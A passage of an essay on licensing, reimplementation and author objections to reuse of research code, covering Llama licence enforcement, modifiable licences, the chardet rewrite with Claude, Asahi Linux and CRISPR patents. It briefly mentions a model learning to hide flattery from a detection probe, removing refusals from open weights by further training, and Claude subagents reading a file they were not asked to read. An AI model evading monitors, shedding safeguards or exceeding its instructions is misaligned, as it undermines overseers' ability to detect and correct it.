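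Reuters observed that Meta had limited ways of enforcing its terms because the models were public. Under a licence like the one for Llama 3.2, Meta could end the agreement and demand deletion, but it could not check whether a military institute in Beijing had complied. Meta needed no technical means to discover the project because the researchers had published a paper about it. Meta might never have learned of a team that kept quiet. Meta's policy for Llama 3 relies partly on outsiders, who can report violations by email.

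Developers can also train a model to refuse forbidden requests. *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (2024) notes that the risks Meta tried to reduce in training Llama 2 match the uses its policy bans. This works better for a hosted service than for downloadable weights, because users who have the weights can often remove the refusals with further training. Meta's *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy* also forbids this, but Meta has the same difficulty detecting it.

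Meta changed its policy to allow use by US government agencies in the same month as the Reuters report, according to RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore (RSIS, 2025). The owner of a restricted model can waive a restriction for users it approves of. A researcher who wrote the military clause into a licence on their employer's behalf could not stop the employer from waiving it.

### Whether an owner could win in court

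An owner who finds a forbidden use and can identify the user still needs a legal claim. For code, that would be copyright infringement, on the reasoning in *Jacobsen*. That case concerned missing notices, which a judge can check in the copied files. A judge would find it much harder to decide whether a use "has the effect of" harming a group. Jewitt and colleagues cite an interview study in which licensing lawyers complained of ambiguous terms and a lack of clear court precedent.

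The copyright status of model weights is unsettled. If copyright doesn't protect them, a user needs no copyright licence to copy them, and the owner has no copyright claim against a user who ignores the licence's limits.

The usual reply is that the licence can also work as a contract. Meta's requirement that users click "I Accept" produces evidence that they agreed. The owner has no such evidence against someone who downloads an unofficial copy of the weights with the terms removed, and the relabelling on Hugging Face suggests this could happen often.

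Mitchell thinks terms can be worth having even if nobody goes to court, because a credible threat deters some people. He limits this to users who read the terms and whom a court or public opinion can hold to account. That includes university laboratories that want to publish and large companies with legal departments, but probably not anonymous harassers or foreign militaries. The users who can be deterred are also the most likely to abandon a harmless project because a clause is vague, so authors who rely on deterrence have a strong reason to define the forbidden use precisely.

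### Licences that the owner can tighten or revoke

All these licences fix their list of forbidden uses at release. Gagnon and colleagues think this is a mistake, because authors can't foresee every misuse of an AI system and opinions about acceptable use change. They propose "Modifiable" variants of existing licences, named by adding an M in front, such as M-MIT. The owner could require everyone to move to a newer version, accept new limits on use or stop using the work.

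So much power over other people's projects would worry most users, and Gagnon and colleagues propose four constraints on it:

- **Uniform application.** The owner must apply a change to all licensees in the same position and can't single out a competitor or a critic.
- **Good faith.** The purpose must be to prevent harm or legal liability, or to deal with faults in the work. An owner couldn't revoke a licence in order to start charging.
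- **Flow-down.** Anyone who has redistributed the work must pass the notice on to their own users.
- **A remediation period.** Users get time to adapt, in proportion to the problem and to the difficulty of replacing the work.

New limits must also be clear enough for users to apply. A ban on "evil purposes" would be too subjective.

Their example is a model that analyses body movement, released to help prevent accidents at work. Its author then learns that somebody is using the model's gait analysis, which examines how people walk, for mass surveillance. Under a Modifiable licence, the author could ban that use for everyone. If the model also turned out to disadvantage women when deciding which workers need a break, the author could ban gait analysis entirely and offer to help correct the bias. If there were too many possible abuses, the author could revoke the licence. In each case users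 would have 30 days to comply.

The example also shows a drawback of treating all users alike. Revocation would take the model away from both the people running the surveillance and a factory using it to prevent injuries. Thirty days might be enough to replace a small library, but Gagnon and colleagues admit that replacing an AI model can require extensive testing. The draft clauses in their appendix don't include a remediation period, so an author who copied them unchanged would promise users no time to make the change.

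Companies might avoid anything under such a licence. Gagnon and colleagues accept this, but reply that many businesses already design their systems to allow switching between language models, and that some authors would release more if they could change their minds later. The claim about authors is plausible, but they offer no data for it. The ability to switch helps companies that can use one model in place of another, but a scientist whose results depend on a particular model can't replace it without repeating the work, and other researchers may need the original model to check those results.

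Notices would also have trouble reaching people. Git cannot send a licence change to everyone who holds a copy of the code, or disable those copies. Gagnon and colleagues suggest a mailing list or automatic alerts from hosting sites, but concede that compulsory registration might look like gatekeeping. No system of notices would reach users who did not want to be found.

### A clause for the probe library

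Group A can write a use limit more easily than most authors because its objection is specific. With its university's agreement, it could have released the library on condition that nobody use the probe's output as a training signal. A court could apply that condition more easily than a ban on harm, and copyright clearly protects the code. A Modifiable licence would have let the university add the condition after hearing of B's plan, but it would have had to impose it on every user.

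The condition would also stop some research that A might welcome, such as an experiment to check whether a model learns to hide flattery from the probe. A could exempt such experiments, but B might then say that its own work qualified.

A would still have to find out about any breach. The training would happen on B's own computers, so A would probably never hear of it unless B published the work or told A, or one of B's employees disclosed it. B might also avoid the condition by writing its own probe from the paper.

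## Reusing the method without the code

A stricter licence on A's code wouldn't bind B if it wrote its own probe, because copyright doesn't cover the method.

### Why the method is free

The leading American case, *Baker v. Selden* (1879), is about bookkeeping. Charles Selden had published a book that explained a new way of keeping accounts and included ruled forms for it. Baker then sold account books that followed a similar plan, with the columns and headings arranged differently. Selden's widow sued, and the Supreme Court ruled for Baker. The copyright covered Selden's explanation, but anyone could use the system itself, because only a patent could have given him exclusive rights to it.

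Congress later put the rule into section 102(b) of the Copyright Act. The section denies protection to any "idea, procedure, process, system, method of operation, concept, principle, or discovery", even when a protected work embodies it. Code embodies the method it carries out, so copyright in the code doesn't cover the method.

The Court of Justice of the European Union reached a similar result for software in *SAS Institute v. World Programming* (2012). SAS Institute sells statistical software, and its customers write scripts in the SAS language. World Programming studied the manuals and a licensed copy of the software to write a rival program that could run those scripts. Nobody showed that it had seen the source code. The court held that the EU's software directive doesn't protect a program's functions, programming language or data file format. It also held that a lawful user may observe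 and test a program to work out the ideas behind it, whatever the licence says. World Programming could still have infringed by copying source code or the wording of the manuals.

Copyright protects more than the literal text of a program, since otherwise a copyist could avoid infringement by renaming the variables. Many American courts use a three-step test from *Computer Associates v. Altai* (1992). The court first describes the original program at several levels of detail, from its overall purpose down to individual routines. It then sets aside everything that copyright doesn't protect, such as ideas, standard techniques and features required for efficiency or compatibility. Finally, it compares what remains with the newer program. In A's library, the court would set aside the step of fitting a classifier to activations because it is a method, but an unusual way of organising the modules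 might remain.

### Clean-room reimplementation

A reimplementation is new code that performs a published method without copying the original code. Developers who expect a lawsuit sometimes use a clean-room procedure, which keeps the people who write the new code away from the old code. In the best-known example, Compaq cloned the BIOS of the IBM PC, the built-in program that starts the computer, in 1982. Willison (2026), in *Can coding agents relicense open source through a “clean room” implementation*, describes how one team of engineers worked out a specification and another built the new BIOS from it. A careful version of the procedure has five steps:

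1. The first team studies the original program and writes down what it does, including its inputs, outputs and file formats.
2. A reviewer, often a lawyer, removes any copied code from this specification, along with any internal detail that the new program doesn't need.
3. The second team, which has never seen the original code, writes the new program from the specification.
4. The second team puts any questions to the reviewer in writing and gets written answers.
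5. Testers run both programs on the same inputs and report differences in behaviour, without quoting the original code.

To show later that they followed the procedure, the developers need records made at the time. The most useful are every version of the specification, the written questions, a dated history of the new code, and signed statements from the second team about what they had seen. Comparing the finished programs adds evidence about whether the new code copies the original.

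The law doesn't require any of this. An American copyright owner who has no direct proof of copying usually has to show that the defendant had access to the original and that the new work is substantially similar to its protected parts. A clean room helps to rebut the claim of access, but developers without one can still win if the similarity isn't substantial. In *Sony v. Connectix* (2000), the Ninth Circuit found fair use even though engineers had copied Sony's PlayStation BIOS while developing a rival product. The finished product contained none of Sony's code.

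Research code has an advantage here because a good methods section already contains much of what the first team would otherwise have to write. An engineer who has read only the paper can start from a specification that the original authors wrote and published.

### The chardet dispute

In March 2026 a maintainer of chardet, a Python library that guesses a text's character encoding, tested how far a developer can depart from the clean-room procedure. Mark Pilgrim created chardet in 2006 by porting Mozilla's detector to Python, and released it under the LGPL, a form of the GPL for libraries. The LGPL's copyleft terms don't extend to programs that merely use the library.

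Pilgrim left the public internet in 2011, and Dan Blanchard took over chardet the next year. According to Blanchard's *chardet rewrite controversy*, it now has over 130 million downloads a month, and its licence kept it out of Python's standard library in 2015. *The relicensing of chardet* (Corbet, 2026) quotes a 2021 comment in which Blanchard said he would change the licence if he could.

Blanchard then rewrote the library in five days with Claude, Anthropic's language model, and released the result as version 7.0.0 under the MIT licence. He kept the name and the public interface, so existing users would receive the new code as an ordinary update. In *The Chardet Controversy*, Meeker dates the release to 2 March and Pilgrim's reply to 4 March.

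Pilgrim replied in a GitHub issue titled "No right to relicense this project", and Willison quotes the exchange. Pilgrim thanked the maintainers for their work, but argued that the LGPL required them to keep modified code under the same licence. He said that calling the new version a complete rewrite was irrelevant because they had "ample exposure" to the original, and that using a code generator gave them no additional rights.

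Blanchard agreed that he had not kept the separation a clean room requires, because he had worked on the old code for over a decade. But he argued that the separation is only a way to make sure new code doesn't derive from old code, and that he could show by measurement that his didn't.

#### What the measurements show

Blanchard used JPlag, a plagiarism detector that ignores variable names and formatting and looks for matching sequences of code. In the GitHub thread, he reported a maximum similarity of 1.29% between version 7.0.0 and the previous release. He later gave the figure as 1.30% and included the older releases for comparison.

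| Versions compared | Average similarity | Maximum similarity |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5.1.0 and 5.2.0 | 99.08% | 99.11% |
| 5.2.0 and 6.0.0 | 3.30% | 80.05% |
| 6.0.0 and 7.0.0 | 0.04% | 1.30% |
| 1.0 and 7.0.0 | 0.50% | 0.65% |

The second row shows why the average can mislead. Version 6.0.0 averaged only 3.30% because Blanchard had added a lot of new training code, but it kept the old detection code unchanged. For version 7.0.0, even the maximum is tiny. JPlag found three matches, which Blanchard identifies as import statements, routine command-line code and a coincidence between two lists of short values.

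These figures are good evidence that nobody copied the text, but weaker evidence that nobody copied the design, because a developer can ask a language model to rewrite a program in a different style. Corbet gives the example of translating chardet into Lisp. A similarity checker would find little in common, but most people would agree that the translation was derived from the original.

Blanchard answers that he changed the design too. The old library ran dozens of detectors in parallel, each keeping its own confidence score. The new one passes the text through twelve stages, each of which either gives an answer or rules out some encodings. He adds that detectors written separately at Google and for Firefox use similar techniques, which suggests that programmers arrive at them because of the problem they are solving. Under the *Altai* test, a court would disregard features of that kind. But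 Blanchard chose these comparisons himself, and he has an obvious interest in the result.

#### What Claude had seen

The evidence about the process is less favourable to him. In the GitHub thread, Blanchard wrote that he had started in an empty repository "with no access to the old source tree". But he later reported, based on the session logs, that he had blocked Claude's attempts on the first day to look through the old repository, but had told it to consult three old files that he had written entirely or mostly himself.

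Two days after Claude finished the detection engine, its subagents (helper processes for smaller tasks) read another old file in full to check how some older settings worked. Blanchard had not asked them to. According to Git's records, he wrote 510 of the file's 567 lines and Pilgrim wrote 32, though Blanchard admits that the file contains design patterns from Mozilla's program.

Claude had also learned about chardet in training. When Blanchard asked it to describe the old library from memory, it explained the main components in detail, with some mistakes, such as a wrong formula and invented names for constants. Claude therefore couldn't count as an implementer who had never seen the original. The same doubt arises whenever a developer uses a model trained on public code to rewrite a well-known open-source project.

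#### Who has the better argument

Pilgrim's argument from exposure is too broad. Exposure establishes access, but an owner without direct proof of copying must also show similarity in something copyright protects. If exposure were enough, Blanchard could never write another encoding detector, because he had volunteered to maintain this one. Richard Fontana, who co-wrote GPLv3 and LGPLv3, saw no basis for requiring the LGPL, since as far as he knew nobody had identified protected material that survived in version 7.0.0. He added that he probably wouldn't have chosen the MIT licence himself. The blog essay *You never actually own a project* takes Pilgrim's side and argues that nothing Blanchard did with Claude gave him the right to relicense.

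Blanchard has the stronger copyright case on the published evidence, although a court might examine the design more closely than a plagiarism tool can. His decision to keep the name is harder to defend. Corbet thinks far fewer people would have objected if Blanchard had released the same code as a new library. Luka Kladaric argues in ShiftMag's *License Laundering and the Death of Clean Room* that the value lay in the name, which users had learned to trust over twelve years. Blanchard accepts that a new name would have avoided most of the controversy, but says many projects would never have switched to the faster version.

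chardet has not returned to the LGPL. Version 7.3.0, released on 24 March, moved it from MIT to 0BSD, which doesn't even require credit. Blanchard explains that this avoids the question of whether anyone can own copyright in AI-generated code. He notes that no court has ruled on AI-assisted reimplementation. Bradley Kuhn of the Software Freedom Conservancy, a charity that defends copyleft, posted as bkuhn that he is leading an analysis of the case and that the analysis will take a long time. He advised anyone using chardet commercially to call a lawyer in the meantime.

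### Rewriting as a way round a licence

Many programmers worried more about the precedent than about chardet itself. A reporter for The Register suggested, in a story reposted in Tux Machines' *Chardet dispute shows how AI will kill software licensing* (2026), that Blanchard might have killed copyleft. Critics pointed out that anyone could have one model describe a copyleft program and a second session write a new version from the description. MALUS, a satirical rewriting service, markets this procedure to companies that don't want to follow open-source licences. Blanchard calls the concern legitimate, but replies that programmers have reimplemented software for decades and that AI has mainly made it cheap enough for individuals.

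Owners of proprietary software face the same problem. In *Recreating Adobe*, Guadamuz (2026) reports that the developer Brandon Thomas used Claude Opus 5.5 to help recreate seven of Adobe's creative applications. Thomas describes them as clean-room reimplementations made from public specifications and observation. His photo editor, for example, relies on Adobe's published specification for Photoshop files. Guadamuz cautions that much about the process is still unclear, including how much of the code Claude wrote.

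### Asahi Linux changes its licence

Unlike Blanchard, who used AI to leave a copyleft licence, the Asahi Linux project adopted one because of AI. Its volunteers adapt the Linux operating system to Apple's own chips, which requires them to work out how undocumented hardware behaves. For years they released most of their own code under the MIT licence so that other open-source systems could use it. In November 2026, they announced in their *Progress Report* (2026) that they were moving to version 2 or later of the GPL.

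It's FOSS's *Asahi Linux Drops MIT and Goes Full GPL* gives the project's reasons. The developers said outsiders had published unfinished code from their personal forks without credit, or had rewritten code with AI to hide where it came from. They believed these outsiders wanted to replace the project and make money from Linux on Apple machines. The developers named nobody, so the accusation is hard to check.

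The new licence does give Asahi some protection. Under MIT, a company could sell a closed product containing Asahi's code, but the GPL would require it to share the source, which makes copying easier to spot. The GPL also helps the project against careless AI rewrites. If someone gives Asahi's source file to a model and asks for a disguised version, the result may well be a derivative work. MIT would require the rewriter to do little more than include a notice, but under the GPL they would have to release the whole derivative under the same licence if they distributed it.

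The licence can't stop someone from reading Asahi's code to learn how the hardware works and then writing a new driver. Finding out how the chip behaves takes most of the effort, and copyright doesn't protect that knowledge. If a court accepted Blanchard's reasoning, a company could rewrite GPL drivers the way he rewrote chardet. The change to the GPL also doesn't affect copies that people already have under MIT. People who removed Asahi's notices were already breaking the MIT licence, so they may ignore the GPL too.

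Honest users bear some of the burden. OpenBSD, another free operating system, relies on Asahi's program for starting Linux on Apple machines. One of its developers, Bryan Steele, complained that Asahi seemed to be relicensing without the consent of all its past contributors. Programmers generally think that MIT code can go into a GPL project if the original notices stay, so Asahi may not need everyone's consent to distribute the combined work. LLVM, a widely used set of tools for building compilers, has been more cautious. It has put new contributions under the Apache licence since 2019, and Hall (2026), in *Eight Years Later, LLVM Puts Relicensing to Bed*, reports that relicensing its older code is only now nearly complete. Linuxiac's *Asahi Linux Moves from MIT to GPL Licensing, Expands M3 Support* says that Asahi has started relicensing but not finished.

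The GPL also gives no help to an author who objects to a particular use, because it sets no limits on purpose.

### Patents with ethical conditions

A patent covers the method itself, so its owner can license some uses and refuse others. The Broad Institute, a biomedical research centre in Massachusetts, has done this with its patents on CRISPR, a technique for editing genes. Guerrini and colleagues discuss such licences in *The Rise of the Ethical License* (2017). When the Broad licensed CRISPR to the seed company Monsanto in 2016, it excluded gene drives, which spread a genetic change through a wild population, as well as seeds that produce sterile plants and work on tobacco for smoking. Monsanto couldn't avoid these conditions by reproducing the technique from published papers, because it needed permission to use it at all.

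The arrangement suits a valuable invention with a few large, identifiable licensees. Research software rarely fits that description, and several obstacles make its authors unlikely to seek patents.

The method may not qualify for a patent. In *Alice v. CLS Bank* (2014), the United States Supreme Court held that running an abstract idea on an ordinary computer doesn't make it patentable. European law excludes mathematical methods and computer programs "as such" from patent protection, but inventors can patent some technical applications of them.

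Timing also makes patents hard to use. American law gives inventors a year to apply after they publish, but in Europe publishing first usually destroys the novelty that a patent requires. Machine-learning researchers tend to post papers as soon as they finish them. To get a European patent, they would have to delay publication until they had filed. They might then wait years for the patent, and the field might have replaced the method by then.

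Obtaining patents in several countries can cost tens of thousands of dollars, and a lawsuit can cost far more. As with copyright, the employer often owns the patent and decides which uses to forbid. A patent can also make it harder for colleagues to check or extend the work. Many European countries exempt experiments on a patented invention, but the American exemption is very narrow.

Authors can also license their patents by accident, because Apache 2.0 and GPLv3 both include a patent licence. If an owner patented a method and then released code for it under Apache 2.0, people who used that code would also have permission under the patent, for any purpose.

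### Rebuilding the probe

If A's university had released the library on condition that nobody use the probe as a training signal, B could give A's paper to an engineer who had never opened the repository. She would collect activations for labelled answers from the layer that A describes, fit a new classifier to them and test it on answers she had set aside. Standard software fits the classifier, so writing the code might take her a few days. Obtaining labelled answers could take longer if A hadn't released its own or had restricted their use.

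The paper might leave out a detail, such as how A averaged the activations over a long answer. She could try the likely options or ask A. Copyright wouldn't protect a single numerical setting, but if she opened A's code to find it, B could no longer say that she had never seen the code. If she used a coding assistant, B should keep the logs, since A's library might have been in the model's training data.

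The stricter licence would therefore have delayed B by days or weeks. A patent might have stopped B, but only if the university had applied in time and claimed something more inventive than a linear classifier.

However, rebuilding the probe has a scientific drawback for B. If B trained a model against the rebuilt probe and the model learned to flatter without being detected, A could reply that the original probe would still have detected the flattery. B can avoid that dispute by using A's code, as the MIT licence that A actually chose allows.

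## Deciding how much weight the author's objection deserves

Group B may legally use A's library, and could rebuild the probe if it had to. Whether it should go ahead despite A's objection depends mainly on A's reason. An author who warns that a use will injure people needs a different answer from one who resents a competitor's profits, even if both are equally angry. Many objections combine several reasons, and a reuser may find only one of them convincing.

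### Grounds for objecting

Most objections rest on one or more of five grounds.

| Ground | What the reuser needs to find out | Suitable answer if the author is right |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Harm to third parties | How likely the harm is, and whether this use adds to it | Change the project, limit its release or drop it |
| Scientific invalidity | Whether the method can support the reuser's claim | Correct or withdraw the claim |
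| The author's reputation | Whether people will think the author took part or approves | Credit the author accurately and deny any endorsement |
| Commercial rivalry | Whether the reuser has kept to the licence and given credit | Put right any missing credit, then go ahead |
| Politics | Whether the author objects to an act or only to who the users are | Treat an objection to an act as a claim of harm |

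#### Harm to third parties

Soon after the Second World War, a scientist at an aircraft company asked the mathematician Norbert Wiener for a copy of a paper to use in a guided missile project. Wiener had written it during the war for the US government's National Defense Research Committee. He refused in an open letter in the Atlantic Monthly, *A Scientist Rebels* (Wiener, 1947). He pointed out that the government owned the paper, so the scientist could ask there. He accepted that scholars customarily give information to anyone who seriously wants it, but he thought Hiroshima and Nagasaki had shown that this was "not a necessarily innocent act". He expected armies to use guided missiles only to kill foreign civilians indiscriminately, and he didn't want to take part.

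Wiener knew that his refusal would achieve little. The scientist he refused could get the paper elsewhere with enough effort, so his protest was only "pro forma", but he was glad of the chance to raise the issue in public. Strand recounts in *The ‘Rebellious Scientist’ Who Inspired Kurt Vonnegut* that Wiener also cancelled a talk that January at a symposium on calculating machines because the military was paying for it. In *Pure Science*, an article in a Trotskyist newspaper, Fenwick (1947) called the refusal honourable but "of limited utility".

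Air-defence missiles now shoot down aircraft and other missiles over cities, so one part of Wiener's reasoning, that guided missiles gave civilians at home no protection whatsoever, no longer holds. An engineer who planned to build air defences could have taken Wiener's letter seriously and still concluded that it didn't apply to his project.

Joseph Redmon gave a similar reason for leaving computer vision research. He had co-created YOLO, a fast open-source program that detects objects in pictures. In a tweet of 20 February 2020, reproduced in The Decoder's *Well-known AI researcher quits*, he wrote that he had loved the work but that "the military applications and privacy concerns eventually became impossible to ignore". According to Synced's *YOLO Creator Joseph Redmon Stopped CV Research Due to Ethical Concerns* (2020), he was replying to a discussion of a new rule that submissions to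 the NeurIPS conference must describe the work's broader impact.

YOLO continued without Redmon. El Bruno (2020), a blogger, names Alexey Bochkovskiy, Chien-Yao Wang and Hong-Yuan Mark Liao as the developers of the fourth version. Redmon's tweet didn't ask anyone to stop, so they weren't defying him, but his reason was public. How much it should have troubled them depends on what the fourth version let armies and police forces do that the third version didn't.

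Redmon also said that the technology had "almost no upside and enormous downside risk", as quoted in the newsletter item *Code No Evil*. That was an exaggeration even then. The issue of Import AI (2020) that covered YOLO's later history also listed a paper on detecting kiwi fruit flowers in an orchard. His concern about surveillance was much better founded, but someone can share it and still use YOLO to count flowers.

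#### Claims that the science can't support

In August 2019, geneticists published a study in *Science* of about 475,000 people's DNA. They found several genetic variants that were loosely correlated with whether people said they had ever had sex with someone of the same sex, but concluded that nobody could use these variants to predict an individual's behaviour. In early October, the American entrepreneur Joel Bellenson released "How Gay Are You?", an app based on their findings. For $5.50, customers of the online shop GenePlaza could upload their genetic data and receive a score, according to Nature's *Controversial ‘gay gene’ app provokes fears of a genetic Wild West* (2019).

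Twelve of the scientists wrote to GenePlaza, calling the score "a total misrepresentation of the conclusions of the work" (quoted in Robitzki, *Scientists Call For Removal of App Claiming to Detect Gay DNA*). They asked GenePlaza to remove the app or, "at minimum", to stop claiming that it drew on their research.

Bellenson replied that the app had always carried a warning that it wasn't predictive. The week after the letter, he renamed it "122 Shades of Gray" and added a note that the study's authors weren't affiliated with it. GenePlaza removed it on 24 October. By then more than 1,660 people had signed a petition against it, and many scientists had attacked it on Twitter, so it is hard to tell how much the authors' letter contributed.

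Objections of this kind are the easiest to check, because anyone can compare what the reuser claims with what the paper concludes. Bellenson's warning didn't justify selling the app, because people buy a score thinking it means something, and a customer who believed the warning had no reason to pay.

When the false claim is in a book, a public reply may be enough, because readers can compare the two. Violent Metaphors' *Genetics professors unite in criticism of Nicholas Wade's book* (2014) describes a joint letter that leading geneticists signed that year, criticising a book by the journalist Nicholas Wade. The signatories included researchers whose papers he had cited to support his argument. Someone who has just received a test result at home may never see such a reply, so the scientists have a better reason to ask for the product's removal.

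Bellenson lived in Uganda, where gay sex was punishable by life in prison. The petition's organiser, the geneticist Joseph Vitti, also objected to the app because he feared that the authorities there might use a customer's result as evidence. Bellenson called this an "absurd scenario", saying a government could learn more from people's social media accounts. He overlooked people who keep their sexuality off social media. A prosecutor could use even a worthless score against them, so correcting the scientific claim wouldn't have removed the danger.

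#### Reputation, rivalry and politics

The geneticists' minimum request was partly about their reputation, because customers might have thought that the app had their backing. A reuser can usually meet this kind of request easily, by describing accurately where the method came from and saying that its authors weren't involved. Such a request deserves less sympathy if the author is worried about an unfavourable result, because other researchers need to know about a failed replication even though it may damage the author's standing.

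Commercial rivalry is a poor reason to stop someone from reusing code if the author chose a permissive licence. The Asahi developers had a stronger complaint, that people had removed their names, but the remedy is to restore the credit.

Political objections vary more in how much weight they deserve. Treefinder's author barred people in countries whose immigration policies he opposed from using his program, which builds evolutionary trees. Chef Sugar's author removed his code because a company that used it had a contract with the American immigration agency. A biologist who compares plant genes in one of the barred countries does nothing to migrants, so the first objection deserves very little weight in that case. The second concerns the company's own conduct, so the company should examine it like any other claim of harm.

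### Reasons to defer to the author

Even if an author's objection is about serious harm, the reuser has to decide whether it counts for more because it comes from the author.

Authors usually know their method's faults better than anyone else, because they have seen the runs that failed and the results that didn't fit into the paper. The geneticists could say immediately that a score for one person would be meaningless, and Bellenson should have believed them. But many objections depend on how people will behave, which is outside this expertise. Wiener was an authority on the mathematics of control, but his letter relied on a forecast about war, which an army officer or a historian might have made just as well.

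Authors also bear some responsibility for what they make possible. Before he left the field, Redmon wrote that researchers should consider the harm their work might do and try to reduce it, because "We owe the world that much" (The Decoder). Wiener wrote that he had to take "a serious responsibility as to those to whom I disclose my scientific ideas".

This kind of responsibility can guide an author's decisions about their own work, such as whom to help and what to publish next. It also gives the author a good reason to speak up and the reuser a reason to listen, but it doesn't give the author the right to decide for the reuser, who will be more directly responsible for the result. It isn't always a reason to withdraw from the research, either. Some of Redmon's colleagues thought he was an ideal person to continue it.

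Nobody can recall published code, so the deepfake developer who told an interviewer that it was impossible to stop objectionable uses was partly right. But developers still have many smaller choices after release, such as refusing to fix a bug for a particular user or declining to add a feature that would mainly serve harassers. Being unable to prevent misuse therefore reduces their responsibility less than some developers think. The excuse is weaker still for reusers, who can always choose not to use the code.

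A third argument for deference is that ignoring authors' objections will make them less open. Both Wiener and Redmon held work back. Wiener told Atlantic Monthly readers that he didn't expect to publish anything that might do damage "in the hands of irresponsible militarists", and Redmon never produced a fourth version of YOLO.

Their decisions are weak evidence for the argument, however. Both men withdrew because they were worried about armies and surveillance, not because a colleague had ignored a request, and courtesy from university researchers would not have reassured them. Wiener also kept publishing on closely related subjects. In *The Dilemma of a Scientist in the Age of Cybernetics* (Wiener, 1948), a passage from his book on control and communication, he explained that a fast computer could act as the central nervous system of an automatic machine, an idea that would have interested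 an engineer working on missiles. Deference might still persuade some authors to release more, particularly in small fields where people meet often, but two famous examples are not enough to estimate how many.

### Reasons not to give the author a veto

Merton's norm that nobody owns a finding is a good answer to an author who says "this is mine", but it doesn't help B judge a warning. If training against the probe would produce a model that misleads people, B has the same reason to stop whether it hears this from A, a student or a stranger.

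A veto would be most dangerous when the author's work is wrong. The author may not welcome tests of whether the published method fails, and could use the veto to forbid them.

The dispute over the genetics app shows how an author's interests can affect their view of misuse. The scientists called the app a distortion of their study. GenderSci Lab (2019), a research group, noted that many scientists had meanwhile asked whether anyone should have done the study at all. Borsa, Miyagi and colleagues (2024), in *The New Genetics of Sexuality*, later argued that the app was typical of a field that builds scores for individuals from very weak correlations, not "a rogue misapplication of responsible science". Only three of the five variants the study first identified held up when the scientists checked them in other data, and their estimate of the total genetic contribution to the behaviour went as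 low as 8%.

This criticism doesn't excuse Bellenson, who sold a score even though the study stated that its results couldn't predict an individual's behaviour. But by treating the app as an outsider's error, the study's authors could avoid asking whether their own research had encouraged it. Critics like Borsa and colleagues could point this out because they didn't need the authors' permission.

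#### Authors who disagree with one another

A veto also requires somebody who can speak for the work. ArduPilot, an open-source autopilot for drones and other vehicles, has three founders, a team of current developers and contributors in many countries. On 1 June 2025, Ukraine's security service used drones running ArduPilot to attack long-range bombers deep inside Russia. Janes' *Operation Spiderweb* (2025) lists five target airbases, one of which escaped because the munitions exploded on the way. Hamill's *Battlefield vibe coding and the open source future of drone warfare* (2025) reports a Ukrainian claim that the drones destroyed up to 40 bombers and an American estimate that they hit about 20 and destroyed 10.

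Two of ArduPilot's founders commented on X, and neither objected. Chris Anderson wrote that the software was "destroying large parts of the Russian air force" and added "Crazy". Jason Short wrote, "Not in a million years would I have predicted this outcome," and said he had just wanted to make flying robots. ITC.ua's *The drones that destroyed the Russian planes were controlled by ArduPilot software* (2025) describes the software's creators as "delighted", but the posts it reproduces express astonishment more than pleasure.

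The development team had taken a firmer position seven years earlier, when it adopted a code of conduct in which developers pledge not to "knowingly support or facilitate the weaponization of systems using ArduPilot" (ArduPilot, 2018). Contributors may not modify the software for weapons, or knowingly design, test or use armed systems that run it. More recently, ArduPilot has instructed AI assistants that contribute code never to generate anything that supports weaponization.

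These rules apply to contributors and their tools. ArduPilot's *License (GPLv3)* states that other people may use the code "without any authorization or involvement from our team". The project is more protective of its name, a registered trademark in the United States, and asks companies to put it only on products that aren't intended to cause harm.

Contributors disagreed about military use long before the attack on the bombers. In a forum thread, *To what extent is this ecosystem used in military cases?*, a developer called such use regrettable and said the team could do little except refuse to support or advertise it. Another participant had always "cringed a bit" at the features for dropping flour or fruit, because aiming a bomb involves the same calculation. A third defended people who used the software to protect civilians. In another thread about electronic warfare, *Does anyone know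 how well ArduPilot stands up against EW?*, a participant described weaponization as "a very divisive subject".

A Ukrainian engineer who wanted to respect the authors' wishes would have had trouble finding out what they were. The code of conduct makes clear that the team doesn't want to help with weapons, so the engineer shouldn't ask its members for support. Whether people in a country under attack may use published code to destroy the aircraft that bomb them depends on the ethics of self-defence. The code of conduct can't settle that question, because writing an autopilot gives nobody special authority on it.

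Amanda Brock, who runs OpenUK, an organisation that promotes open technology, would leave such questions to legislators and regulators. She told Hamill that restricting open source because of the drone attack would be like banning knives after a stabbing. The comparison is a fair argument against regulating the software, but it is less useful to an individual engineer, who may have to decide whether to help with something the law allows.

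#### Permission that the author gave knowingly

An objection is less persuasive if the author foresaw the use and allowed it. ArduPilot's developers pledged not to work on weapons but kept the code under a licence that lets anyone else use it for them, which suggests that they accepted such uses as a consequence of openness. A is in much the same position, since its README shows that it foresaw this kind of training when it released the library.

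This argument has limits. Researchers often choose an open licence because a funder or employer expects one, or because they approve of most uses and hope that a polite request will deter the rest. An author also can't knowingly accept a use that never occurred to them, as Short's surprise shows. And if A claims that the training will hurt people, pointing to the licence doesn't address that claim.

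Together, the arguments support taking an author's warning seriously, but not obeying it automatically. A reuser should investigate the warning, especially if it concerns how the method works, and then act on what they find. If the author's reason is good, the reuser should heed the warning for that reason.

### Questions to ask, in order

The order below starts with the question most likely to settle the matter early.

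1. **Is the stated reason true?** The reuser should ask the author for evidence and compare it with the paper. A small experiment can often test a claim about the method. If the claim turns out to be false, or the real complaint is about rivalry, the reuser can usually go ahead after correcting any problem with credit or endorsement.

2. **How severe is the harm, and can anyone undo it?** Researchers can correct a mistaken figure in a paper. They can't retrieve model weights that strangers have downloaded, or erase a test result that a customer's family has already seen. If the harm would be grave and permanent, the reuser should pause even when the evidence for it is incomplete.

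3. **Does this reuse add to the harm?** Wiener's correspondent could get the paper from someone else, and Bellenson told Nature that he had put his app together in a weekend. If many people can easily do the same thing, one person's refusal prevents less. It may still prevent something, because a polished tool attracts users who could never have built one. Also, several people who each tell themselves that somebody else would do it may all be wrong.

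4. **Would another tool do the job?** A substitute is worth the effort only if it avoids the harm. If an author objects to what a method does, new code for the same method leaves the objection exactly as it was.

5. **Who else should have a say?** The people at risk may know of dangers that neither the author nor the reuser has considered. In Ganna, Verweij and colleagues (2019), in *Genome Studies Must Account for History-Response*, the geneticists said that they had sought advice from advocates for LGBTQIA+ people before publishing and that UK Biobank, which held much of the data, had approved the study. Two critics, Holm and Ploug, still argued that the broad consent given by the biobank's participants didn't stretch that far. Consultation won't always produce agreement, but it can bring out an objection of this kind before the work starts.

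A reuser who can't settle the first question may still be able to run the experiment on a private machine and decide later whether to release the result. The experiment may supply the evidence needed to settle the question.

### The probe library with a strong reason and a weak one

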